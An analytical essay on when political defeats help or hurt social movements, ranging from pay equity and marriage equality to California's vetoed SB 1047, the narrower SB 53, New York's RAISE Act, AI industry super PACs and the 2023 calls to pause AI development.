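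Losing a lawsuit can also teach people how to argue for their cause. For *Rights at Work* (1994), McCann studied more than a dozen American campaigns for pay equity, the principle that jobs held mostly by women should pay as much as comparable jobs held mostly by men. He interviewed over 140 union and feminist activists. Even where the courts did nothing about wage discrimination, litigation gave reformers a language of rights for defining and pressing their cause. In Washington State, the public employees' union lost its case on appeal in 1985, but the state soon agreed to raises.

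Employers also learned from the pay-equity cases that activists lost. *From the Job's Worth to the Person's Price* draws on 1,380 archival documents, 98 interviews with pay specialists and 593 questionnaires from 1985. Employers learned from the judges' opinions that they could reduce their legal risk by setting pay by the market instead of by evaluating each job. Organisations then moved away from job evaluation, which campaigners had relied on to show that two jobs were comparable. The defeats may therefore have made pay equity harder to achieve, while also making the activists more capable. Interviews with activists alone would reveal only the gain in capability.

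A defeated campaign may also gain publicity. In *The Upside of Losing*, Depoorter weighs the attention a lost case can attract against the harm of a bad precedent. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take Susette Kelo's house for private redevelopment, and more than 40 states responded with laws limiting the practice, though many of those laws were weak. But campaigns can't count on this attention. The animal-rights group PETA sued the marine park SeaWorld, arguing that keeping orcas violated the constitutional ban on slavery, and a judge dismissed the case. Dorf thinks the lawsuit may have raised some awareness, but far less than the documentary *Blackfish* did.

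Kelo had a home to lose, which may partly explain the reaction. In an experiment reported in *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* (2014), people judged a grievance more unjust, and were more willing to act on it, when it involved a loss rather than a missed gain. That is discouraging for safety advocates, because nobody loses an existing protection when a legislature rejects an AI bill.

Defeated campaigns can also leave behind experienced people and new alliances. Beckwith's *All is not lost* examines mobilisation after the British miners' strike of 1984–85, which ended when the men went back to work without an agreement. Women in mining towns had run kitchens and raised money during the strike. When the government announced in 1992 that it would close 31 pits, women's groups organised again and set up protest camps at some of them, but most of the pits closed anyway. Gay activists had also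 raised money for the strikers, and in 1985 the miners' union helped pass a gay-rights resolution at the Labour Party conference.

### Explaining the defeat

Karen Beckwith has compared the stories that defeated movements tell about themselves. According to Wiklund's *Smart management of defeat*, Beckwith found that whether people give up depends on how they describe the defeat. Those who conclude that somebody fooled them are likely never to try again, because being fooled is shameful.

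Members of a movement may disagree about whether they lost. Before the 2015 climate summit in Paris, activists argued over their protests at the 2009 summit in Copenhagen. Those who remembered the protests as a defeat cited it to argue for new tactics, while those who remembered them as a success wanted to carry on as before.

The best-known case of a movement without a usable story is the Knights of Labor, an American workers' organisation that admitted many people the craft unions excluded, including unskilled labourers. *Knights Across the Atlantic* puts its membership at around 10,000 in 1878 and 50,000 in 1883. Membership had passed 700,000 by 1886, when the Knights lost a big strike on the south-western railways and employers formed associations to break the organisation. By 1890 it had about 100,000 members, and it never recovered.

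The sociologist Kim Voss's book on the Knights of Labor combines case studies and statistics with comparisons between the United States and Europe. In a separate chapter, *The collapse of a social movement*, she examines how the Knights organised, what political openings they had and how they interpreted events. She argues that they lacked what she calls a fortifying myth, a belief that makes a defeat understandable and keeps up hope until conditions improve. Without one, many workers took the defeat as proof that organising the unskilled had been a mistake. The craft unions that outlasted the Knights mostly kept to skilled men.

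Voss thought harsher repression mattered more than the story. Solidarities' *The Collapse of the Knights of Labor* reports that her book gives it as the main reason American labour became weaker and more conservative than labour in Western Europe. A better explanation of the defeat would not have given workers back the jobs they had lost for joining the Knights. Blaming the story also risks circular reasoning, because a historian who knows that a movement collapsed will find it easy to call its story inadequate. A fairer test would collect leaders' explanations in the weeks after many defeats and use them to predict which movements recover.

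The history of American steel suggests that people can reinterpret a defeat. In 1892 the steelworkers' union lost a violent strike at Homestead, Pennsylvania, and according to *Only in Exceptional Cases* the works then stayed open to non-union labour for more than four decades. The organiser William Foster complained in 1919 that thirty years of failure had made union officials pessimistic. In 1936 a new generation of organisers held a rally at Homestead to honour the men killed there, and U.S. Steel recognised their union the next year. But a 1935 federal law protecting workers' right to organise probably did more than the rally to win that recognition.

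### Marriage equality in the United States

The American campaign for same-sex marriage seems to be one of the best examples of a movement that advanced through its defeats. Couples lost their first cases in the 1970s. After Hawaii's highest court suggested in 1993 that it might rule for same-sex couples, Congress barred federal recognition of their marriages and Hawaii's voters let their legislature ban them. Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004, and voters in 13 other states approved constitutional bans that year. By mid-2012, about 30 states had such bans. Three years later, the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide.

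Some defeats fit NeJaime's account closely. In July 2006, Washington State's supreme court upheld a ban on same-sex marriage, reasoning that limiting marriage to opposite-sex couples encouraged procreation. *Winning By Losing, Ctd* (2012) reports that the writer Dan Savage immediately argued that his side was winning by losing. The state legislature created domestic partnerships in 2007, gave them nearly all the rights of marriage in 2009 and voted to legalize same-sex marriage in 2012. However, Washington had a sympathetic legislature and no constitutional ban. Legislators in states with a constitutional ban could not have done the same even if they had wanted to. NeJaime pointed out in 2011 that activists had faced no such obstacle after Bowers.

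Opponents of same-sex marriage also gained from a defeat in court. In May 2008 California's supreme court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. According to NeJaime's *Before Losing* (2025), conservative Christian groups used the ruling to mobilise voters, who approved Proposition 8, a constitutional ban, that November with 52% of the vote.

That result set off protests across the country. It also led canvassers in Los Angeles to visit people who had voted for the ban and ask them why. The canvassers developed a method of long, personal conversations. A later trial in Miami found that a ten-minute conversation of this kind reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

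Proposition 8 also led two famous lawyers from outside the movement to bring a federal lawsuit that the established gay-rights groups considered too risky. The groups were right that they might lose a great deal, but they had little control over whether the suit went ahead. NeJaime describes how they tried to slow it down and narrow the legal question. In 2013 the case ended on a technicality that allowed marriages to resume in California.

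Maine voted on same-sex marriage twice, which allows a rough separation of the effects of losing from the general shift in opinion. In November 2009, voters repealed a new same-sex marriage law, with 47.1% voting to keep it. In November 2012, 52.6% voted to legalize same-sex marriage, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. Between the votes, campaigners went door to door and largely replaced arguments about rights with talk of love and commitment. But Gallup's polls show national support rising from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, or about 1.7 points a year. That trend amounts to 5.2 points over three years, which would account for nearly all of Maine's gain without any lessons from 2009. Turnout was also much higher in 2012, when the vote coincided with a presidential election.

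The defeats may have contributed to the national trend, since every ballot fight got people talking about same-sex marriage. But support also rose in Canada and Britain, where parliaments legalised it without a long series of lost referendums, so most of the change in American opinion would probably have happened without the defeats. The defeats did produce experienced organisations that were ready to use the change when it came.

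The campaign for same-sex marriage also prompted state bans, which could have lasted. The Supreme Court struck them down in 2015 by five votes to four. *Litigation Strategies Again* (2016) warns against drawing lessons from long shots that happened to succeed, and counts this ruling as one. Had one justice voted differently, people might now cite the campaign as an example of acting too soon.

### Defeats that weaken a movement

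Not everyone wants to keep campaigning after a defeat. *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity* surveyed 420 supporters and 419 opponents of marriage equality in Australia before and after the country's 2017 vote on the issue. Winning united the supporters, while the opponents split into four groups. One accepted the result and withdrew, another still cared about the cause but did somewhat less for it, and two recommitted themselves, one with its old methods and the other with new ones.

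An average across all the opponents would have hidden this result. The result also suggests how a beaten movement can become both smaller and more extreme, if its moderates leave and its most committed members stay. The movement could then look livelier to its own leaders. But the study compared people with very different politics, so losing may not explain every difference between them.

*I get knocked down but I get up again*, by Yip, Thomas and colleagues, used the same vote to test what keeps people involved. It found that making a cause their own, rather than taking part because of outside pressure, helped to sustain supporters after a failure. Related experiments have given mixed results. If the finding holds, people who joined an AI campaign out of conviction should stay involved longer than those who joined because it was in the news.

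Donor fatigue after a defeat is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. NeJaime writes that losses may make fundraising harder but doesn't measure the effect, and his earlier work gives examples of defeats that brought in money. Both could happen to the same campaign if a shocking defeat attracted many small gifts within a month but led a foundation that had funded three years of work to stop.

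In 2025 NeJaime complained that people were using his idea to excuse lawsuits that had little chance of success. His example is United States v. Skrmetti, in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Tennessee could ban gender-affirming medical care for minors. If the challengers had accepted their loss in the appeals court, that decision would have bound only the few states under that court. By appealing, they risked a nationwide ruling against them, and the Supreme Court issued one. New Hampshire's legislature soon gave final approval to the state's first bans on such care. Another appeals court relied on Skrmetti in a different area of law, letting a Georgia county exclude transition surgery from its employees' health insurance.

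NeJaime wants lawyers to consider three things before they sue: how a loss would affect the law, whether they could still turn to other parts of government, and how the public and the movement's own members would interpret it. Skrmetti looked dangerous on all three. Republicans hostile to the cause controlled Tennessee's government, and by the time of the ruling they also held Congress and the presidency. But he doesn't call the lawsuit a mistake. Dozens of lawyers could have brought a similar case, and the civil-liberties group that ran this one may have reasonably thought it would do better than they would.

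### Narrow losses compared with narrow wins

Union elections, like referendums, allow a comparison of narrow losers with narrow winners. DiNardo and Lee (2004) studied votes on unionization at American workplaces between 1984 and 1999. A union win had little effect on a business's survival, employment or output, and its effect on wages was close to zero.

On those measures, a union that narrowly lost gave up very little. A recognised union still has to bargain for a contract, and the employer may concede almost nothing. Safety advocates might similarly find that a narrowly defeated AI law would have achieved little, in which case they lost mainly time and reputation. But DiNardo and Lee measured what happened to employers, not how many members, how much money or how many organisers each union had left, which is what losing forward concerns.

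Winning a union vote seems to mobilise workers politically, at least for a while. Their campaign donations rose by about 11% after a win, but only in the election cycle of the vote. The balance of their giving shifted towards Democrats for longer, by 12 percentage points over six years. Researchers comparing workplaces that won with those that lost would struggle to find effects like these if losing mobilised people just as strongly.

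Ballot measures show more clearly whether losing campaigns catch up. Gill and colleagues estimate that in American towns that voted on protecting open land, a narrow defeat led to 0.47 more later votes on the subject within five years than a narrow victory did, and to 0.28 more measures passing. But the winning towns had already passed one measure, so the losing towns were still about 0.72 of a measure behind, and on average their funding never caught up.

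So defeat did not discourage these campaigners, but it did not leave them better off than winning. Like the other referendum evidence, this compares losing with winning and doesn't show how losing compares with never having tried.

### When losing forward happens

The literature suggests several conditions that make a gain from defeat more likely. Anyone can check them against a particular campaign, ideally within a year or two of its defeat:

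1. **Another forum is open.** Campaigners can name a legislature, court, agency or company that has the power to act and whose leaders did not oppose them. NeJaime cites the legal scholar Catherine Albiston, who expects defeats to be more useful when opposing factions control the courts and the legislature.
2. **The defeat binds nobody else.** No precedent, constitutional amendment or overriding law stops that other forum from acting.
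3. **The organisation is still there.** A year after the defeat it has at least as many active members, regular donors and experienced staff as it had before the campaign.
4. **Members share an explanation that leaves them something to do.** Asked separately, most give the same reason for losing, and it is one that they could change or wait out.
5. **The allies stayed.** Groups that joined for this fight have since signed, funded or organised something else with the campaign.
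6. **The defeat made a harm visible.** News coverage or polls show more people aware of the problem afterwards, and the increase is larger than in similar places without a campaign.

The first two conditions explain much of the contrast between Bowers and Skrmetti. They also explain why the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act passed in 2009. The Supreme Court had rejected Ledbetter's equal-pay claim based on its reading of a statute, which Congress could change, and Democrats, who already controlled Congress, had just won the presidency.

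AI bills largely meet the second condition when they fail quietly in one state, because a veto in California has no legal force in New York. A federal law that overrode state AI rules would be much more like the marriage bans. If a state campaign alarmed companies enough that they lobbied successfully for such a law, the campaign's option cost could be far larger than the loss of the original bill.

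The other conditions are weaker guides, because an organisation may be thriving as a result of public support that was growing anyway. A campaign can also more easily appear to meet them without becoming stronger. For example, it may add thousands of names to its mailing list while losing the few people who knew how to draft a bill.

Most accounts of defeat also come from groups that survived it. Voss opens her chapter on the Knights by remarking that failure is an unpopular subject among scholars of social movements. McCann's activists and NeJaime's lawyers came from causes that lasted long enough for someone to study them, while a group that broke up after its first defeat has no staff left to explain what it learned. Researchers could avoid this bias on AI by listing every group that campaigned for a state AI bill in a given year, recording its staff, donors and members before the vote,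 and recording them again two years later. Groups that had closed would have to stay in the data, with their staff, donors and members counted as zero.

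## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed its veto

SB 1047 is probably the best-known American AI safety bill to have failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and a narrower bill by the same author became law exactly a year later. After the veto, people on both sides predicted its effects in writing, so two years of events now provide a rough test of their forecasts.

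### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its three sponsors had different interests. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worried about catastrophic risks, and Encode Justice organised young people on AI issues. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics. The three apparently made a deal and combined their wish lists, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

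AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the bill's final text under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of those models. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to check before release whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

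From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers using enough capacity to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations, which could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027.

Wiener had already weakened the bill. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that he removed the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe over negligent safety practices and dropped a planned oversight division. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), the August amendments limited fines to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat, although a court could still order developers to fix a dangerous flaw.

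The amended bill also required developers to take "reasonable care". Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that developers already have this duty under American common law, so the bill mostly made it explicit. They think the first draft drew unnecessary criticism because it included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language.

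### The vote and the veto

Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic came round to it after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who represented San Francisco. Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9.

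Newsom vetoed the bill shortly before the deadline. He objected that it covered only the largest models and that it applied strict standards to even their most basic functions, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He also wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities.

Many of the bill's supporters thought Governor Newsom was hiding his real reasons for the veto. Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody on either side had wanted the bill to cover small models, and pointed instead to lobbying by technology investors. One of them, Ron Conway, had helped Newsom defeat the 2021 recall. The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the technical dispute may have chosen the safer course.

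Advocates would draw different lessons from these explanations. They can redraw a bad threshold, but a better one would not have satisfied a donor who wanted no bill at all. If Kousser was right, advocates needed to give the governor's office more confidence in the evidence. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature, so he may never have learned what the governor would accept.

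### Forecasts made after the veto

Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, expected four kinds of damage:

1. **Cover for inaction.** Politicians elsewhere could say that if California, with its wealth and its taste for regulation, would not pass a safety bill, they had no reason to.
2. **Doubts about enforcement.** Most leading AI companies are in California, so other governments would wonder whether the state would help enforce their rules.
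3. **Lasting polarisation and harder fights.** Supporters could no longer present safety rules as common sense, and organised opponents would meet the next bill early. SB 1047 had been "the easiest that AI safety policy was ever going to get".
4. **Discredited compute thresholds.** Opponents could quote Newsom against any later bill that used them.

Leicht thought the polarisation would have happened even if Newsom had signed the bill. He also said that his forecasts did not show the campaign had been a mistake from the start.

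SB 1047's supporters expected its influence to outlast the veto. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from Wiener's office, quotes Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as saying that the bill had inspired a national movement and "we're just getting started". Wiener predicted that the coalition's work would continue to produce results.

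Other supporters warned the industry that it had rejected the mildest law it would ever be offered, and that people far more hostile to technology would write the next one. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, also feared such an alliance. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he advised safety advocates to break the bill into smaller pieces and try audits, whistleblower protections or transparency. He thought serious work on any of these would produce something sensible.

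### A narrower law in California

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025, the group reported in favour of transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and warned against relying on any single threshold.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, and he amended it to follow the report. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Critics still won further cuts. The bill lost a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost whistleblower protection. Wiener also raised the annual revenue threshold for developers' main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

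The enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident where it helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evades control. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

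Companies write these frameworks themselves, and the law sets no safety standard that models must meet. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a company can now be fined for breaking its current framework, which makes SB 53 stronger than a voluntary promise.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislators agreed to narrow it. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

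The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also copied California's $500 million revenue test. But New York kept some stricter terms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's financial regulator can write further rules and will run a new oversight office that large developers must help fund.

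| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each model; report incidents in 15 days | Much the same as SB 53, but report incidents in 72 hours and register with the state |
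| Liability | For failing to take reasonable care against critical harms, with damages and court orders | For missing or false documents, unreported incidents or breaking its own framework | For failing to report or giving inaccurate information |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed fines of about $10 million for a first violation and about $30 million for a later one, even for the cheapest newly trained model it covered. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The new laws mostly let officials and the public see what companies are doing, whereas SB 1047 would also have let the state punish a company for a careless release.

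### Super PACs

In August 2025, while RAISE awaited the governor's signature and SB 53 was close to passage, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

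A rival network called Public First supports stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, which opposes federal efforts to freeze the states' progress.

Their biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) put total spending by groups supporting him at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and had told both camps that he would not take his cues from either of them.

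His defeat is therefore weak evidence that voters punish politicians for regulating AI. In an interview summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise concluded that the industry's groups had made AI more visible to voters.

The networks' overall records are hard to interpret because both could achieve them by backing likely winners. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, with two still to come, and that Public First Action had won every race except Bores's. In November, Leading the Future lost a Senate race in South Carolina, the competitive general election on which it had spent the most, at $4.8 million.

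White (2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called. But AI groups accounted for only about a third of the two industries' spending, and by late October they had put 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The results suggest that this money won few close races. They can't show whether it deterred legislators from writing AI bills, an effect that may have been more useful to the donors.

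### Attempts to override the states

Opponents who lose in a state legislature can ask the federal government to override, or preempt, the state law. President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". His administration's later policy framework called for preempting state laws that regulate AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act prime targets.

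An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress. Both states also prepared for a federal standard. They can let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following federal ones if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict.

The federal government introduced a framework for testing advanced models in June 2026, and a draft federal bill from Anthropic became public in October. Both followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities had changed the debate in Washington, so it is hard to attribute either to California's 2024 veto.

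### How Leicht's forecasts did

The prediction that California would give others an excuse not to act has mostly proved wrong in the United States. Less than 15 months after the veto, Hochul presented New York's law as an extension of California's. The veto may still have discouraged legislators in the year before SB 53, or in other countries, where Leicht expected much of the damage. To show that, researchers would need to find politicians who cited the veto when they rejected a safety bill.

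SB 53 only partly addresses the doubts about enforcement. It lets California fine a company that hides an incident or breaks its own framework, but gives the state no new power to stop the illegal training runs and dangerous models that Leicht had in mind.

His forecast of polarisation and harder fights was more accurate, though the votes alone suggest otherwise. SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0, whereas SB 1047 had drawn nine votes against. SB 53 won that support partly by asking for much less, and its backers had to keep cutting it. Nationally, advocates now face a permanent, well-funded opponent that did not exist in 2024. The division is mainly between camps within the industry and its critics rather than between parties, since both super PAC networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

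The forecast about compute thresholds was wrong in the most obvious sense, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use SB 1047's figure of 10²⁶ calculations. California added a revenue test and told its technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year. Critics such as Dickinson and Frazier kept attacking such thresholds in 2025 but did not keep them out of law.

That outcome also casts doubt on Newsom's explanation of his veto. He had objected that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models, then signed a bill that puts its main duties only on companies with large revenues. He may have minded the threshold less when it triggered publication requirements instead of liability, or it may never have been his main objection.

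Ball's advice matched the next bill more closely than either side's predictions did. He had suggested transparency, whistleblower protection and audits, and California enacted the first two but not audits. The supporters who had threatened the industry with a harsher bill were wrong, at least about the next one.

### What the losing side kept

The sponsors hoped that even a loss would start something, and judging by whether their allies stayed for another fight, that hope has held up fairly well. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action returned to sponsor SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists support from labour, civil society and AI safety groups, and from Anthropic, which had hesitated over SB 1047.

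A list of sponsors does not show whether the groups kept their staff and donors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund might have run short of money, moved its people to other work or decided that others could manage SB 53 without it. The movement had more money by 2026, but much of it came from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the rules. Opponents also cited that money in criticising Wiener, who ran for Congress with more than $3 million of support from Public First Action.

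The fight may have improved the advocates' reputation on the left. Some socialists had dismissed warnings about AI as advertising by technology companies. Astral Codex Ten called left-wing magazines' coverage of SB 1047 surprisingly favourable, and said the campaign had proved that people worried about extinction would oppose powerful companies. This is a supporter's impression from a few articles, but it is the opposite of the reputational damage that Leicht and others feared.

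Wiener's career did not suffer either. In November 2026 he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, although she had endorsed his opponent (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). He was already well known before SB 1047, so his victory does not show that the bill helped him. Pho warns in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (2026) that writing the country's first state AI safety law does not guarantee a new member much influence over AI in Congress.

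### What the failure caused

On one account, SB 1047's defeat led to a weaker law that could pass. The documents support this unusually well. Newsom convened the expert group after his veto, the group recommended transparency, and the text of SB 53 endorses its principles. But the documents better explain why the law took the form it did than why it passed at all. If Ball was right, Wiener could have introduced a transparency bill in 2024 and perhaps passed it a year earlier. On the other hand, SB 53 may have looked moderate only because legislators remembered SB 1047, and the committee's analysis does open by comparing the two.

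New York provides a partial comparison, since its legislature passed the RAISE Act without an earlier defeat. Its governor, Kathy Hochul, also refused the strong version and settled for one centred on transparency. That suggests a limit to what the governor of a large state would sign in 2025, whatever had happened to earlier bills. However, Hochul had SB 53 to copy, so the two states are not independent cases. Without the fight in California, New York might have passed a stronger law or none.

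Critics of SB 1047 came together while the bill was still moving through the legislature, which fits poorly with a second account that blames its defeat for creating the organised opposition. The attempt to pass the bill united them, and they would have had at least as much reason to stay organised if it had become law. Bores's bill did pass, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to keep him out of Congress.

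The attempt to pass SB 1047 may still have contributed to the super PACs. Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill, and its founders then helped fund Leading the Future. OpenAI also opposed the bill, and its president became another large donor. But Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund Fairshake, a super PAC that supported the cryptocurrency industry in the 2024 elections. The firm's founders knew how to use a super PAC and could afford to do it again as soon as any legislature threatened their AI investments.

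That favours the remaining account, in which growing AI capabilities and money would have produced both the laws and the opposition even without SB 1047. Public anger about AI spread to matters the bill never touched. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links that anger to some of the Democrats' victories. With so much at stake, companies would probably have entered politics on a large scale by then even without the bill. This account is weaker at explaining details such as the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which both later laws took from SB 1047.

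Most likely, SB 1047 shaped the later laws and brought some opponents together early, while the industry's growth determined how much they could spend. If so, the bill's failure had a smaller effect on the opposition than Leicht expected, and its main option cost is what SB 53 leaves out. In the two-period model, a failed attempt changes only the chance that a later one succeeds. Here the later attempt did succeed, but the resulting law was worth less to people who wanted audits, a shutdown requirement and liability for careless releases. How much of that loss the failure caused depends on whether Newsom would ever have signed those provisions.

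After his election, Wiener said he still wanted Congress to require testing, audits and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He also opposed any broad override of state laws and described himself as only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress. If Congress adopts his proposals, the veto will have delayed those safeguards by a few years. But California could lose much of what it gained with SB 53 if Congress instead replaces the state laws with a weaker national standard.

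## Public calls for a pause and the range of acceptable policy

SB 1047 would have let companies keep training more powerful models as long as they took precautions. In the spring of 2023, other safety advocates had already publicly called on them to stop. People who work on AI policy still disagree about how those calls affected the range of policies considered acceptable.

### What the calls of 2023 asked for

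The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted a six-month halt that outsiders could verify and covered every important developer. They wanted governments to impose the halt if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the six months, companies and independent experts would agree on safety rules for advanced systems. Policymakers would work on new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm.

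A week after the pause letter, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted governments to shut down large computing clusters, track AI chip sales, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

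The extinction statement of 30 May named no policy. Its organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window". According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they thought people found such concerns difficult to voice.

No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, then announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and went on to build more powerful models. The pause letter and the TIME article therefore failed to bring about what they called for. The extinction statement's success is harder to judge because its organisers mainly wanted people to talk about the danger.

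### Objections to the pause itself

Some critics would have opposed a pause even if calling for one did no political damage. The pause letter's first reference was a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the four publicly rejected the letter because they thought it drew attention away from harms AI companies were already causing.

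The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng rejects the extinction argument altogether. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he compares fear of AI with fear of nuclear power, and blames the latter for millions of deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. The comparison assumes that fears about AI are also exaggerated, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Ng also writes that the extinction message has largely failed and that "our community beat it back". His evidence is a British study of messages about AI, apparently the Social Change Lab trial in which the extinction message did little to mobilise people. But that trial compared messages at a single point in time, so it can't show that critics had weakened any of them.

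Others feared advanced AI but objected that a pause was unworkable because nobody had clear criteria for starting or ending one, or a good way to enforce it. Some readers of Yudkowsky's proposal also objected that he was willing to risk one catastrophe to prevent another. One, who was also frightened of AI, wrote that risking nuclear war might be worth it for someone 99% sure of doom, but not for someone who put the chance below 20%.

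Yudkowsky's defenders replied that treaties on dangerous weapons also depend on a willingness to use force. They pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But Israel had nuclear weapons and Iraq and Syria did not, so those strikes are weak evidence of what would follow an attack on a data centre in China, which has nuclear weapons of its own.

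### Small wins or plain speech

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that the image of an Overton window misleads advocates. People who try to open a window rarely shut it by accident, but a radical proposal can make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable. Policymakers have little time, so they rely on signs of credibility and consensus. Levin thought effective groups in Washington usually won small measures that were hard to reverse and that made the next request a smaller step.

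One of Levin's examples was the reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI, which authorized a government office to collect information about advanced models. Levin expected officials to build on it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so small wins are sometimes easy to reverse.

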